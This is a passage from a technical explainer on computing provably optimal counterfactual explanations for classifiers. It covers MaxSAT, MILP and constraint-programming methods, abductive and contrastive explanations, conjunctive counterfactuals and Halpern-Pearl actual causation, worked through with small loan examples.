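The tolerance is also absolute, so it matters most when the nearest counterfactual is very close. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* reports a test of MACE with ε = 0.001 on random forests, with 20 people per dataset. The summed L1 distances were 1.2 times the optimum on credit-card data and 1.1 times on census data. These excesses are small, but a reader who takes "nearest" literally would not expect them.

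According to Karimi and colleagues, a very fine tolerance has a different drawback. It can produce a counterfactual in which a few dollars in an account decide a loan, and the applicant may not trust it. They reasonably attribute this to the classifier's decision boundary and suggest that the counterfactual is still useful to whoever maintains the classifier.

### Weighted MaxSAT

A MaxSAT encoding expresses the distance as soft clauses, so the solver minimises it directly. Raevskaya and Lehtonen published this formulation for random forests in 2025, and Khouna and colleagues restate the L1-distance part. *Optimal counterfactual explanations for random forests with MaxSAT*, an Aalto University master's thesis with the same title as Raevskaya and Lehtonen's paper, stresses that users can customise the distance.

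Let a stand for "income ≤ 50", b for "income ≤ 80" and c for "debt ≤ 20", as before. The lender approves when income is above 50 and, in addition, either income is above 80 or debt is at most 20. As hard clauses, that is (not a) and (not b or c). The clause (not a or b), which keeps the two income thresholds consistent, is hard too. The soft clauses describe the applicant as they are now:

| Soft clause | Weight | What violating it means |
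|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | income rises from 40 past 50 |
| b | 0.3 | income goes on from 50 past 80 |
| not c | 0.2 | debt falls from 30 to 20 |

An income above 80 violates both a and b, whose weights sum to 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, the scaled distance from 40 to 80. The weights are the lengths of the steps between thresholds, so they always add up to the L1 distance.

According to ocean-py's *Source code for ocean.maxsat._explainer*, the library solves the MaxSAT version with a program called RC2, which raises a lower bound on the total weight of violated soft clauses until it finds a solution that meets the bound. RC2 begins by requiring all the soft clauses and looks for sets of them that cannot all be satisfied along with the hard clauses, known as unsatisfiable cores. Here the hard clause (not a) contradicts a, so every solution violates a weight of at least 0.1. Next, b and (not c) together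 contradict the hard clause (not b or c), so every solution must also violate at least one of these two soft clauses. The smaller of their weights is 0.2, which raises the bound to 0.3. Violating (not c) and keeping b satisfies all the hard clauses with a total violated weight of exactly 0.3, so this solution is optimal.

This answer involves no tolerance, because the solver compares a finite number of possible objective values. The disadvantage is that a basic search from below finds no counterfactual until it finishes. The ocean-py library exposes only the final solution.

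### Minimal correction subsets

Suppose we want all the sensible ways to get the loan, not only the one with the lowest weight. A correction subset is a set of soft clauses whose removal makes the remaining clauses satisfiable. It is a minimal correction subset (MCS) if no smaller set contained in it is also a correction subset. The loan example has two MCSes, {a, not c} and {a, b}, with weights 0.3 and 0.4. The set of all three soft clauses is a correction subset but not a minimal one, since an applicant who earns more than 80 doesn't need to cut debt.

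*Exact and approximate determination of the Pareto set using minimal correction subsets* (2022) notes that an optimal MaxSAT solution corresponds to the smallest minimal correction subset (MCS), or to the one with the lowest total weight if the clauses are weighted. This is because if a solution violated more soft clauses than necessary, satisfying one of them would give a better solution.

Boumazouza and colleagues apply this idea by making the clauses from the decision diagram hard and each feature value of the case a soft clause. They prove that the MCSs are exactly the minimal sets of yes-or-no features that change the decision when flipped. Removing a clause lets its feature take either value, but every feature freed by an MCS must flip, because otherwise its clause would not have needed removing. On their synthetic naive Bayes classifiers, a case had on average 3 such sets when the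 classifier had 5 features, 101 when it had 16 and 364 when it had 25.

They define a counterfactual by this kind of minimality, so a set of five reversals can qualify even when a set of one also does. Which sets are minimal also depends on the soft clauses. If we replace the threshold clauses with "income stays at 40" and "debt stays at 30", the only MCS is the income clause, since raising income alone is enough. The L1-nearest counterfactual changes both features, so it doesn't correspond to an MCS.

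The hard clauses must also rule out impossible applicants. The decision diagram for the loan rule gave the clauses (q or p) and (q or not p or r), where q is "income above 80", p is "income above 50" and r is "debt at most 20". If these are the only hard clauses, reversing q alone can be a minimal correction even when it produces an impossible applicant, who earns more than 80 but not more than 50. Adding the hard clause (not q or p), which means that any income above 80 is also above 50, removes this answer.

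### Branch and bound

OCEAN, the MILP method, uses a general procedure called branch and bound. The solver first drops the requirement that certain variables be whole numbers. This relaxed problem is usually much easier to solve. It still allows every solution to the original problem, so its minimum distance can't be greater than the true minimum.

For the loan rule, let r be 1 if the applicant qualifies through lower debt and 0 if they qualify through income alone. With debt limited to 50, we can write

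income ≥ 80 − 30r and debt ≤ 50 − 30r.

If r may be a fraction, the cheapest choice is r = ⅔, with income 60 and debt 30, at a cost of 0.2. The lender would refuse that application, but the calculation proves that no counterfactual costs less than 0.2. Next the solver branches on r. Setting r = 0 gives income 80 and a cost of 0.4. If someone stops the run at this moment, the applicant has a valid answer that costs at most twice the optimum. Setting r = 1 gives a cost of 0.3, and since no branches are left, 0.3 is optimal. (Linear programs have no strict inequalities, so OCEAN requires values on the upper side of a threshold to exceed it by a small constant.)

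The solver can also discard a branch without exploring it if its relaxed cost is no lower than that of the best answer so far, so tight bounds save work. The bound of 0.2 above was loose because the formula allowed debt to rise to 50, which never helps. If we write debt ≤ 30 − 10r instead, the relaxed cost is 0.4 − 0.1r, which has a minimum of 0.3 at r = 1. Since r is already a whole number there, the solver finishes without branching.

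*Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* introduces OCEAN, a formulation that uses one 0-or-1 variable for each level of each tree. The variable determines whether the path turns left or right at that level. One unit of flow enters at the root and must reach the leaves. Once the solver has fixed the turn at every level, the flow can take only one path, so the variables for the path can be continuous and still come out as 0 or 1. A tree of depth five then needs five 0-or-1 variables, compared with up to 32 if every leaf had its own.

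### Removing values

CPCF, the constraint programming method of Khouna and colleagues, works on the intervals between thresholds. The three income intervals are at distances 0, 0.1 and 0.4 from the applicant, and the two debt intervals are at distances 0 and 0.2. The lender refuses everyone in the lowest income interval, so requiring approval removes it. The nearest remaining income interval is at distance 0.1, which gives a lower bound of 0.1 on the counterfactual's distance before any search.

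Suppose the solver then tries an income above 80 and finds a counterfactual at distance 0.4. It now searches only for nearer ones, which rules out the top income interval and leaves only the middle one. Approval in the middle interval requires a debt of at most 20, so the solver finds the counterfactual at distance 0.3. It then searches for one nearer than 0.3, but no combination remains, which proves that 0.3 is the minimum distance.

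### Stopping early

If a solver stops early, the gap between the distance of its best counterfactual and the lower bound is the most that a longer run could improve the answer. If the distance is 0.4 and the bound is 0.35, a longer run could reduce the distance by at most 0.05.

Khouna and colleagues found that CPCF improved its answers faster than OCEAN early in the search. They say that, of the four exact methods they compared, only these two give usable intermediate answers. That seems to understate MACE a little, because after the fifth call in the loan example its algorithm also has a counterfactual, at distance 0.1563, and a proved lower bound of 0.125. However, MACE makes no progress within a call, so the interval between these two values doesn't shrink while a call is running, even if the call is very long.

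### Adding constraints

All of these methods accept extra conditions without changing the search. If the applicant can't reduce debt this year, MACE adds "debt = 30" to the formula in every call. The same seven calls then end with the interval from 0.1953 to 0.2031, which contains the new optimum of 0.2. For MaxSAT, (not c) becomes a hard clause, which leaves {a, b} as the only MCS. A MILP solver gets the equation debt = 30, and a CP solver deletes the lower debt interval. Any lower bound proved without the new condition remains valid.

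*Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* lists conditions that link several features. A logical implication between two yes-or-no features, such as "a doctorate implies a first degree", becomes x₂ ≥ x₁. Limits on time or other resources become inequalities on the total the person would have to spend. Linear relations can tie one change to another. Suppose the applicant can put at most 40% of any extra income towards the debt:

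30 − debt ≤ 0.4 × (income − 40).

Cutting debt by 10 now requires an income of 65, for a total distance of 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45, so raising income past 80 becomes the nearest option at 0.4. OCEAN can include this inequality directly because it represents the actual values of income and debt. The inequality would be harder to include in CPCF, because incomes of 51 and 65 fall in the same interval but only 65 allows the repayment.

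### What happened when age could not change

Karimi and colleagues added such constraints in their experiment on census records, which come from a dataset called Adult. They took 500 people whom the random forest had put in the unfavourable class and computed the nearest counterfactual for each, with ε = 0.00001. Many of these counterfactuals changed the person's age, and some made the person younger. For the people affected, they ran the search again, once with age fixed and once with age allowed only to rise:

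| Distance | Counterfactuals that change age | Average added distance if age is fixed | Counterfactuals that lower age | Average added distance if age cannot fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 13.2% | 9.0% | 3.6% | 0% |
| L1 | 20.4% | 100.3% | 7.4% | 61.3% |
| L-infinity | 84.4% | 32.8% | 34.2% | 13.9% |

The small increases under L0 mean that most people had another counterfactual with the same number of changes. Of the 66 people whose L0-nearest counterfactual changed age, 8 could instead change only their occupation, and 19 only their capital gains. Under L1, the alternatives were much farther away.

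Karimi and colleagues conclude that the forest's predictions are strongly correlated with age, which could be unfair or unlawful in a real decision. The L1 result supports this conclusion. The 84.4% under L-infinity is weaker evidence, because L-infinity counts only the largest change. If another feature has to move by 0.2, the solver can also move age by up to 0.2 without increasing the distance, so age may change even when it doesn't need to. Some of the age changes must have been necessary, or fixing age would not have added 32.8%, but we can't tell from the table how many. A more direct test would fix every feature except age and have the solver look for a counterfactual. An "unsatisfiable" result would prove that changing age alone can't change that person's outcome.

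### More than one counterfactual

To offer a person several options, Karimi and colleagues run the search repeatedly. After each run, they add a clause requiring the next counterfactual to differ from every earlier one in at least one feature. Their example is a borrower called John, whom a logistic regression predicts will default on a loan. His latest bill was $370, his latest payment was $40, and he has some university education. With age, sex and marital status constrained, three of the answers were:

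| | Latest bill | Latest payment | University degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| John now | $370 | $40 | some |
| Option 1 | $368 | $1,448 | some |
| Option 2 | $0 | $1,241 | some |
| Option 3 | $0 | $390 | graduate |

The two-dollar change to the bill in option 1 is probably slack within the 0.001 tolerance used here, so John would not need to make it.

Requiring counterfactuals to differ in one feature is a weak constraint when features are continuous. After returning income 51 and debt 20, the loan search could return income 50.9 and debt 20. Karimi and colleagues also describe a stronger version that sets a minimum distance between every pair of counterfactuals. If that minimum is 0.2, measured by the average distance, the next answer for the loan applicant is an income just past 80 with debt unchanged.

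Threshold variables offer another way to avoid near-duplicates. After finding {a, not c}, we add the hard clause (a or not c), so no later solution can violate both. This excludes every other combination of an income above 50 and a debt of at most 20, including pointlessly cutting debt while earning more than 80. The next solution is {a, b}. Adding (a or b) makes the hard clauses unsatisfiable, which proves that these two are the only minimal options.

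Each new counterfactual is the nearest one that the earlier ones leave available. The resulting set need not be the best of its size, because a different first choice might have allowed two nearer options that are still far enough apart. DiCE chooses its counterfactuals jointly but doesn't prove that they form the best set.

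## Can the guarantee cover more than a single point?

A solver can prove that no approved case is nearer to the loan applicant than one with an income just past 50 and a debt of 20. The proof covers that case and the nearer ones, all of which the lender refuses, but not the other cases around it. The lender still refuses an applicant who reaches an income of 51 but only gets their debt down to 21. More features make this worse, because the proof holds only if every feature outside the counterfactual's changes stays the same. Someone who spends a year raising their income also grows older and may move house or change jobs.

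A smaller rule lets us check every case by hand. Suppose a second lender looks at three yes-or-no features: whether the applicant has a permanent job (x₁), savings (x₂) and a guarantor (x₃). It approves when

(x₁ and x₂) or x₃.

Of the eight possible applicants, the classifier refuses only (0,0,0), (0,1,0) and (1,0,0). Applicant (1,0,0), who has a job but no savings or guarantor, asks for an explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues use this formula and case, without the loan story, as the example in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*.

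### Abductive and contrastive explanations

An abductive explanation answers the question "why this decision?". It is a minimal set of features whose values alone guarantee the decision. With f for the classifier and x₀ for the original case, a set A guarantees the decision if

for every x, if x agrees with x₀ on all features in A, then f(x) = f(x₀).

A set of features whose values guarantee the decision is an abductive explanation if no smaller set contained in it also guarantees the decision. The applicant's only abductive explanation is {2,3}, savings and guarantor. An applicant with neither is refused whether or not they have a job. Lacking just one of the two doesn't guarantee refusal, since the lender approves applicant (1,1,0), who has no guarantor, and applicant (1,0,1), who has no savings.

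A contrastive explanation answers "why not the other decision?". It is a minimal set C for which

there is an x that agrees with x₀ on all features outside C and has f(x) ≠ f(x₀).

The applicant has two contrastive explanations, {2} and {3}. The case x that establishes a contrastive explanation is called its witness. The witness is (1,1,0) for {2} and (1,0,1) for {3}.

When a feature has more than two values, a contrastive explanation guarantees only that some change to the features it lists would alter the decision. For the first lender, {income} is a contrastive explanation because an income of 81 with the same debt would bring approval, even though an income of 60 would not. This is one reason to distinguish contrastive from counterfactual explanations. Marques-Silva notes that some authors use the terms interchangeably although the explanations can differ.

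Contrastive explanations also give a test for discrimination. In *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, Liu and Lorini (2021) call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as gender, can alter it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when at least one of its contrastive explanations contains only protected features. In their example, a lender requires applicants to be employed and to be either male or a property owner. Alice is employed but is neither male nor an owner, so she is rejected. Her contrastive explanations are {gender} and {ownership}, and the decision is biased because the first contains only a protected feature.

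### Hitting-set duality

A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that the abductive explanations of a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. In the example, the only minimal set that hits both {2} and {3} is {2,3}, and the minimal sets that hit {2,3} are {2} and {3}.

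A set of features A guarantees the decision when every counterfactual changes at least one feature in A. The features that a counterfactual changes always include a contrastive explanation, so A guarantees the decision exactly when it shares a feature with every contrastive explanation. Conversely, changing features in a set C can change the decision exactly when the features outside C don't guarantee it. This means that the features outside C contain no abductive explanation, so C shares a feature with every abductive explanation.

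The 2020 paper derives the result from Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faulty systems. The classifier and the opposite decision are hard clauses, and the applicant's values are soft clauses. The contrastive explanations are then the minimal correction subsets from the previous section. The abductive explanations are the minimal unsatisfiable subsets, the smallest sets of soft clauses that contradict the hard ones.

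This lets a solver list both kinds together. It first checks whether the empty set guarantees the refusal. It doesn't. Suppose the counterfactual that shows this shrinks to the contrastive explanation {3}. The smallest set that hits {3} is {3} itself, so the solver next checks whether lacking a guarantor guarantees the refusal. The counterexample (1,1,0) shows that it doesn't and gives the second contrastive explanation, {2}. The smallest set that hits both is {2,3}, which does guarantee the refusal, and the listing is complete.

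It also follows, as Marques-Silva points out, that a feature appears in some abductive explanation exactly when it appears in some contrastive one. The applicant's job appears in no explanation of either kind. Yet if the applicant builds up savings and then loses the job, the lender refuses again. A contrastive explanation identifies what to change, but it can leave out a feature that the new decision depends on.

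### Closest-world counterfactuals

Philosophers ask a related question about sentences such as "if the applicant had had savings, the lender would have approved". The best-known answer comes from Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) explains that, on their account, such a sentence is true if its second part holds in all the possible worlds where the first part is true and that are otherwise most similar to the actual world.

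Liu and Lorini apply this to classifiers with yes-or-no features. The worlds are the possible inputs, and similarity is the number of features on which two inputs agree, so the most similar inputs are the nearest under L0. The most similar applicant with savings is (1,1,0), whom the lender approves, so "if the applicant had had savings, the lender would have approved" is true. But "if the applicant had had savings and no job, the lender would have approved" is false, because that applicant is (0,1,0), whom the lender rejects. Adding a condition to the first part can therefore make a true conditional false. The theory allows this on purpose, since it matches how people use these sentences, but as a result a true conditional about savings does not guarantee approval for everyone who has savings.

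Liu and Lorini prove that reversing all the features in a contrastive explanation always yields a true conditional of this kind. The converse is false. If a lender refused only applicants with both of two defects, it would be true that a refused applicant would be approved with neither defect, but the two defects together would not be a contrastive explanation, because removing one would be enough.

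A single true conditional therefore doesn't require a list of every closest counterfactual. A complete account of the closest ways to get approved does. Ignatiev and colleagues write that account as a disjunction with one term for each counterfactual at the smallest L0 distance. For the applicant, it is

(x₁ and x₂ and not x₃) or (x₁ and not x₂ and x₃).

Leaving out the values that already hold for the applicant shortens this to "x₂ or x₃". The short version is valid only for the closest cases. It is easy to misread as a guarantee, but (0,1,0) satisfies it and is refused.

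To write the disjunction, a solver has to find every contrastive explanation of the smallest size and every witness of each. Their number can grow exponentially with the number of features. With continuous features there may be infinitely many witnesses, since for the first lender every income above 80 is a change to one feature. Compressing the list into the shortest equivalent formula is a separate problem and, as far as anyone knows, harder than satisfiability.

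Measuring the size of changes, as L1 does, raises a different problem, which Lewis illustrated by asking how long a one-inch line would be if it were longer than an inch. For any longer length there is another that is closer to an inch, so no closest world exists. The first lender's condition "income above 50" has the same form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals* gives Stalnaker's reply that in most contexts differences below some threshold don't count. For a loan, the threshold could be one pound.

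### Changing, holding and leaving free

A stronger guarantee would cover every case that contains the change. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) defines two levels of validity. A change is weakly valid if making it in the original case alters the decision, and strongly valid if every possible case containing it has a different decision from the original. Getting savings is only weakly valid, because (0,1,0) includes savings but has the same decision as the original case. Getting a guarantor is strongly valid. According to Amgoud and Cooper, nearly all existing methods guarantee only weak validity.

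They also prove that no method can always return a strongly valid answer made up only of new values. For example, a lender might approve applicants who have exactly one of two features. An applicant with neither could gain approval by acquiring the first, but only if they don't also acquire the second, so no set of new values guarantees approval by itself.

Adding some of the applicant's existing values to the answer removes the obstacle. The conjunctive counterfactual explanation, which Ignatiev and colleagues introduce, sorts the features into three groups. Some change to the values they have in a witness w, others stay at their original values, and the rest are free to take any value. With C for the changed features and H for those held fixed, the condition is

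for every x, if x agrees with w on C and with x₀ on H, then f(x) ≠ f(x₀).

As with the other explanations, C must be minimal. A targeted version replaces the last part with f(x) = q, for a class q that the person wants.

The applicant has two such explanations:

| Change | Hold fixed | Free | Cases covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get savings | Job | Guarantor | (1,1,0), (1,1,1) |
| Get a guarantor | Nothing | Job, savings | (0,0,1), (0,1,1), (1,0,1), (1,1,1) |

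The job now appears again, as something the applicant must keep while building up savings. Both options change one feature, so they are equally near under L0, but the second covers twice as many cases and doesn't require the applicant to hold anything fixed.

The changed sets, {2} and {3}, are again the contrastive explanations, and Ignatiev and colleagues prove that they always are. Any contrastive explanation satisfies the definition if we hold all the other features fixed, but then the guarantee covers only a single point, the witness. Covering more points depends on finding a small set of features to hold fixed.

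### Why an abductive explanation of the witness is enough

Ignatiev and colleagues find that set by explaining the witness. Let C be a contrastive explanation for the original case, w its witness, and A an abductive explanation for w. By definition, every case that agrees with w on A has the same class as w. If A contains all of C, let H be the rest of A. The witness differs from the original case only on C, so the two agree on H. Changing C to the witness's values and holding H at the original values therefore fixes all of A, which guarantees the new decision for any values of the other features.

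We still need to show that A contains C. Suppose A misses some feature of C. Let u be the case that takes the values of the witness w on A and the original values everywhere else. Since u agrees with w on A, it has the same class as w and is a counterfactual. But u differs from the original case only on features in both A and C, which form a smaller set than C. This contradicts the minimality of C.

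For example, the abductive explanation for the witness (1,1,0) is {1,2}. It contains the changed feature 2, so only feature 1 has to be held fixed. For (1,0,1), the explanation is {3}, which contains only the changed feature, so nothing has to be held fixed. Ignatiev and colleagues state that a suitable abductive explanation exists, but the argument works for every abductive explanation of the witness.

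### The algorithm

The algorithm has two passes. The first starts with all features in C and removes them one at a time, asking the solver whether a counterfactual still exists when that feature keeps its original value. The second starts with all features in A and tries to free each feature outside C, asking whether the new decision still holds for every value. Suppose the solver takes the features in the order 3, 2, 1:

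| Question | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can the decision change with no guarantor? | Yes, (1,1,0) | C = {1,2} |
| And with no savings either? | No | Keep 2 in C |
| Can it change with no guarantor and the job kept? | Yes, (1,1,0) | C = {2} |
| Given a job and savings, can the guarantor vary? | Yes | A = {1,2} |
| Given savings, can the job vary? | No, (0,1,0) | Hold 1 |

The result is the first option above, which is to get savings and keep the job. In the order 1, 2, 3, the first pass removes the job and then the savings from C, which leaves {3}. The second pass frees both of those features and results in the option with a guarantor. A user who wants several answers can list the contrastive explanations and run the second pass on each.

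The algorithm needs to try each feature at most once in each pass. If the decision can't change when a feature keeps its original value, it still can't when more features keep theirs. Similarly, if the algorithm can't free a feature while holding many others, it can't free that feature while holding fewer. With m features, the first pass makes m calls and the second makes at most m minus the size of C. The algorithm uses no distance measure, and the features may be continuous. How long each call takes depends on the classifier and the solver.

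### Extraction compared with listing the closest cases

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the algorithm on XGBoost models for 21 public datasets with 7 to 60 features. The models had 50 trees per class, each no more than four levels deep. The researchers took at most 200 cases from each dataset, 3,755 in total, and ran a MaxSAT solver on a laptop with a limit of 300 seconds per explanation.

The solver finished all the conjunctive explanations, taking 2.1 seconds on average and half a second at the median. A contrastive explanation alone took 0.8 seconds on average, and an abductive explanation of the original case took 1.5. Listing all the closest counterfactuals hit the time limit in 428 cases, about one in nine. If those runs count as 300 seconds each, the average is 52 seconds, and the true average must be higher. The solver listed intervals between thresholds instead of exact values to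 keep the lists finite, but the completed lists still had up to 17,697 entries.

The comparison is between finding one answer and finding a complete list, so a difference in time is expected. The median time for a list was only 2.2 seconds, and the median completed list had 19 entries. The closest-world account can therefore be computed for most of these predictions, but a person would typically have to read about 19 alternatives. For a minority, the list is very long or was not completed.

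### How large the regions are

They also trained a small neural network on each dataset, with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units, and extracted explanations with a MILP solver. These took 0.3 seconds on average, but covered much less:

| | XGBoost | Neural networks | Neural networks, improved witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features changed, mean (median) | 1.97 (1) | 2.06 (1) | 2.06 (1) |
| Features held fixed, mean (median) | 8.24 (7) | 20.58 (17) | 19.31 (16) |
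| Share of features left free | 58.3% | 17.4% | 22.2% |
| Explanations covering only the witness | 0.2% | 21.8% | 11.8% |

The XGBoost figure of 58.3% includes features the model never uses, which are trivially free. Among the features a model uses, an average of 48.9% are free. The extreme case is promoters, a dataset of DNA sequences, where the model uses only one of 58 features. The explanations there leave 98.3% of the features free, but the model uses none of those.

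For more than a fifth of the network explanations, the guarantee covers only the witness. This is partly because a solver asked only for some counterfactual often returns one right at the decision boundary, where a slight change in almost any other feature can bring back the old decision. The witness was at the boundary for 35.1% of the network explanations. The improved version adds one solver call between the two passes. This call keeps the same changed features but moves them to the values at which the new class has the largest margin. It took about 4 milliseconds per case and nearly halved the share of single-point explanations.

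Most of the difference from XGBoost remained. Abductive explanations of the networks' original decisions were also long, averaging 19.7 features against 9.0 for XGBoost, so the counterfactual construction isn't the main cause of the difference. On twonorm, a dataset with 20 features, the networks' explanations left only 3.2% of the features free even with improved witnesses.

Fixing a feature is also a stricter condition for a network than for trees. In a tree ensemble, holding debt at 18 only requires keeping it in the same interval between thresholds. A network's score can respond to any change in debt, and the guarantee covers only the exact value. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) describes a way to relax this condition for abductive and contrastive explanations by replacing single fixed values with sets of values. The features in each explanation stay the same, so the hitting-set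 duality still holds. Widening a witness's abductive explanation this way would enlarge the region that a conjunctive explanation covers.

### Minimal does not mean nearest

A contrastive explanation is a minimal correction subset, which is not necessarily the smallest set that works. The order of the features determines which minimal set the first pass finds. In the same experiments, DiCE found a counterfactual with fewer changes for about one in eight XGBoost predictions.

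Minimality also does not limit how far each feature moves. For the first lender's applicant, the only contrastive explanation is {income}, so the algorithm returns an income above 80 with debt left free. It cannot return the L1-nearest counterfactual, which changes both features. Improving the witness can increase the distance further, because a wider margin usually requires a larger change. Ignatiev and colleagues mention that the same step could minimise the size of the change instead, but such a witness would tend to lie near the boundary, where more features must stay fixed.

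Running the second pass on a nearest counterfactual from one of the earlier methods gives both nearness and a region. In a counterfactual with the fewest possible changes, the changed features form a contrastive explanation, so the proof above applies directly. An L1-nearest counterfactual also works, as long as no constraint links the features. Resetting any changed feature to its original value would shorten the distance, so it must restore the old decision. Every abductive explanation of the new case must therefore include that feature. For the first lender, the second pass shows that income and debt must both stay at their new values. Expressed as intervals, the guarantee covers every applicant with an income above 50 and up to 80 and a debt of at most 20.

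### Keeping to the fixed features

Ignatiev and colleagues stress that a person doesn't have to change the fixed features, so a long list of them is less of a burden than it looks. But "change two things and keep twenty others exactly as they are" is still hard to read, and some of it may be impossible to follow. For example, if building up savings takes two years, the person's age will change in that time.

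The order in which the second pass tests features gives some control over which ones become free. The first feature tested becomes free if any abductive explanation of that witness leaves it out, so it makes sense to start with age and other features that a person can't keep constant. If age turns out to be necessary, another contrastive explanation or another witness may avoid that requirement.

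Explanations are long partly because the guarantee covers every combination of values of the free features, including combinations that never occur. A feature may have to stay fixed only because of an impossible case. Liu and Lorini's framework can exclude such cases, for instance applicants recorded as both male and pregnant. The guarantee can also be limited to cases within some distance of the one being explained. Marques-Silva describes abductive explanations restricted in this way as a recent line of research for neural networks, where unrestricted ones have been hard to compute.

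The recommended change may also alter a fixed feature. For example, an applicant whose income rises may pay off debt or take on more, and if debt is on the fixed list, the guarantee then no longer applies. The first lender's applicant avoids this problem by raising income past 80, because debt is then free to vary without affecting the approval.

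## Can the classifier itself be treated as a causal model?

With full model access, a classifier is already a structural causal model. Each tree vote or hidden unit is a function of earlier values, and the software computes them in order. We know these functions exactly, whereas most causal models describe the world, where equations such as those linking income and debt are hard to establish. We can also intervene on the classifier by overwriting the value of a hidden unit and running the rest of the computation. This lets us ask which feature values caused a decision, as well as which changes would reverse it.

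### Actual causes

The simplest test for a cause is the "but-for" test used in law, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) illustrates the test's weakness with a well-known example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle anyway, so Suzy's throw fails the test.

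Halpern's definition is the third version of one that Halpern and Judea Pearl first published in 2001. A set X of variables, with their actual values, is an actual cause of an outcome if it passes three steps:

1. The variables in X really had those values, and the outcome really occurred.
2. For some new values of X, the outcome no longer occurs. While making this change, we may freeze any other variables at the values they actually had. The rest follow their equations.
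3. No smaller set contained in X passes the first two steps.

In the bottle example, the model needs a variable for whether each rock hits. Billy's rock did not hit, so we freeze that fact and remove Suzy's throw. The bottle then stays whole, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because whichever facts we freeze, Suzy's rock still hits when we remove his throw.

The two earlier versions also let us set the other variables to values they did not have. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and tests the new version on examples. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) arrives at twelve formal definitions, one equivalent to Halpern's. A proof that something caused a decision therefore depends on the definition of causation, much as a proof of nearness depends on the distance measure.

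### Independent features

If the only variables are the features and the output, and no feature affects another, freezing makes no difference. Changing X leaves the other features at their actual values anyway, and freezing the output would only stop it from changing. Step 2 therefore checks whether some input that agrees with the original outside X gets a different class, and step 3 requires X to be minimal. Together, these steps match the definition of a contrastive explanation. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) uses the same observation about freezing in one of its proofs.

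The causes of the second lender's refusal in the previous section are therefore the applicant's lack of savings and lack of a guarantor. To find these causes, we only need to know the class of each possible input, not how the lender computes it.

### Same decisions, different causes

Suppose a lender approves anyone with a guarantor (x₁) or savings (x₂), and an applicant has both. If the software simply computes "x₁ or x₂", removing either feature alone doesn't change the approval, so the only cause is the two features together.

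Another lender's software checks for a guarantor first, and considers savings only if there is none. Let B stand for approval by the savings check:

B = x₂ and not x₁  
output = x₁ or B.

This software makes the same decision as the first for all four possible applicants. For the applicant with both features, B is 0. If we freeze B at 0 and remove the guarantor, the output becomes "0 or 0", a refusal. The guarantor alone is therefore a cause, so the pair is no longer minimal. Savings are not a cause, because an applicant with a guarantor is approved with or without them.

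A small neural network can have the same structure, with a hidden ReLU unit B = max(0, x₂ − x₁) and approval when x₁ + B is at least 0.5. Other arrangements give other causes:

| Output | Internal variables | Features that cause the approval at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ or x₂ | none | x₁ and x₂ together |
| x₁ or B | B = x₂ and not x₁ | x₁ |
| x₂ or A | A = x₁ and not x₂ | x₂ |
| A or B or C | A and B as above, C = x₁ and x₂ | x₁ alone, and x₂ alone |

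In the last row, we freeze A and B at 0, and removing either feature then makes C 0 as well. Halpern discusses all but the third of these structures, using the example of a forest fire with lightning and a dropped match. Halpern considers the difference in answers a merit, because including B in a model suggests that we care about how the outcome came about.

All four classifiers refuse only (0,0), so that input is their nearest counterfactual. The second row gives "x₁" as the cause, but the applicant would still get the loan without the guarantor, because the software approves (0,1). The causal test used an internal state that no input produces, in which the applicant has savings and no guarantor but the savings check does not approve. The answer could help an auditor who wants to know which check led to the approval, but it doesn't show how to get a different decision.

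Queries cannot identify this kind of cause, because the four classifiers return the same output for every query. Even with full model access, the causes depend on which intermediate results we treat as variables. Compiling a classifier into a decision diagram, for example, preserves every decision but discards the original internal steps, so it can change the causes.

### Checking a cause with a SAT solver

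Step 2 is difficult because we have to choose which variables to freeze. With 30 other variables there are about a billion choices, and Halpern proves that the check is NP-complete even when the candidate cause is a single variable. *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (Ibrahim, Rehwald and Pretschner, 2019) uses a SAT solver to make the choice. It considers only true-or-false variables, so changing a candidate means reversing its value. Every other variable must either follow its equation or keep its actual value.

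To test the guarantor in the second row of the table, the solver gets these conditions, where y is the output:

not y  
not x₁  
x₂  
(B equals "x₂ and not x₁") or (not B)  
y equals "x₁ or B".

The solver can satisfy them by making B false. This breaks B's equation, which means B is frozen. To test savings instead, we replace the second and third lines with "x₁" and "not x₂". The last line then makes y true, which contradicts the first, so the formula is unsatisfiable and savings are not a cause.

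To check minimality, Ibrahim and colleagues list all solutions of a second formula, which lets each variable in the candidate cause keep or reverse its value. If the candidate cause is the guarantor and savings together, one solution removes the guarantor but leaves savings in place, which shows that savings are unnecessary.

None of the 12 models tested was a classifier. Five were textbook stories, such as the rock-throwing one. Others described the theft of a company's master key and a leak in undersea oil and gas production. The largest were artificial trees, one of them joined to another small model. Trying every choice often produced no answer within five minutes on models with more than 30 variables. On the models with about 4,100 variables, the SAT method took up to 8 seconds in the reported cases, and under 4 seconds when it used one formula for both steps.

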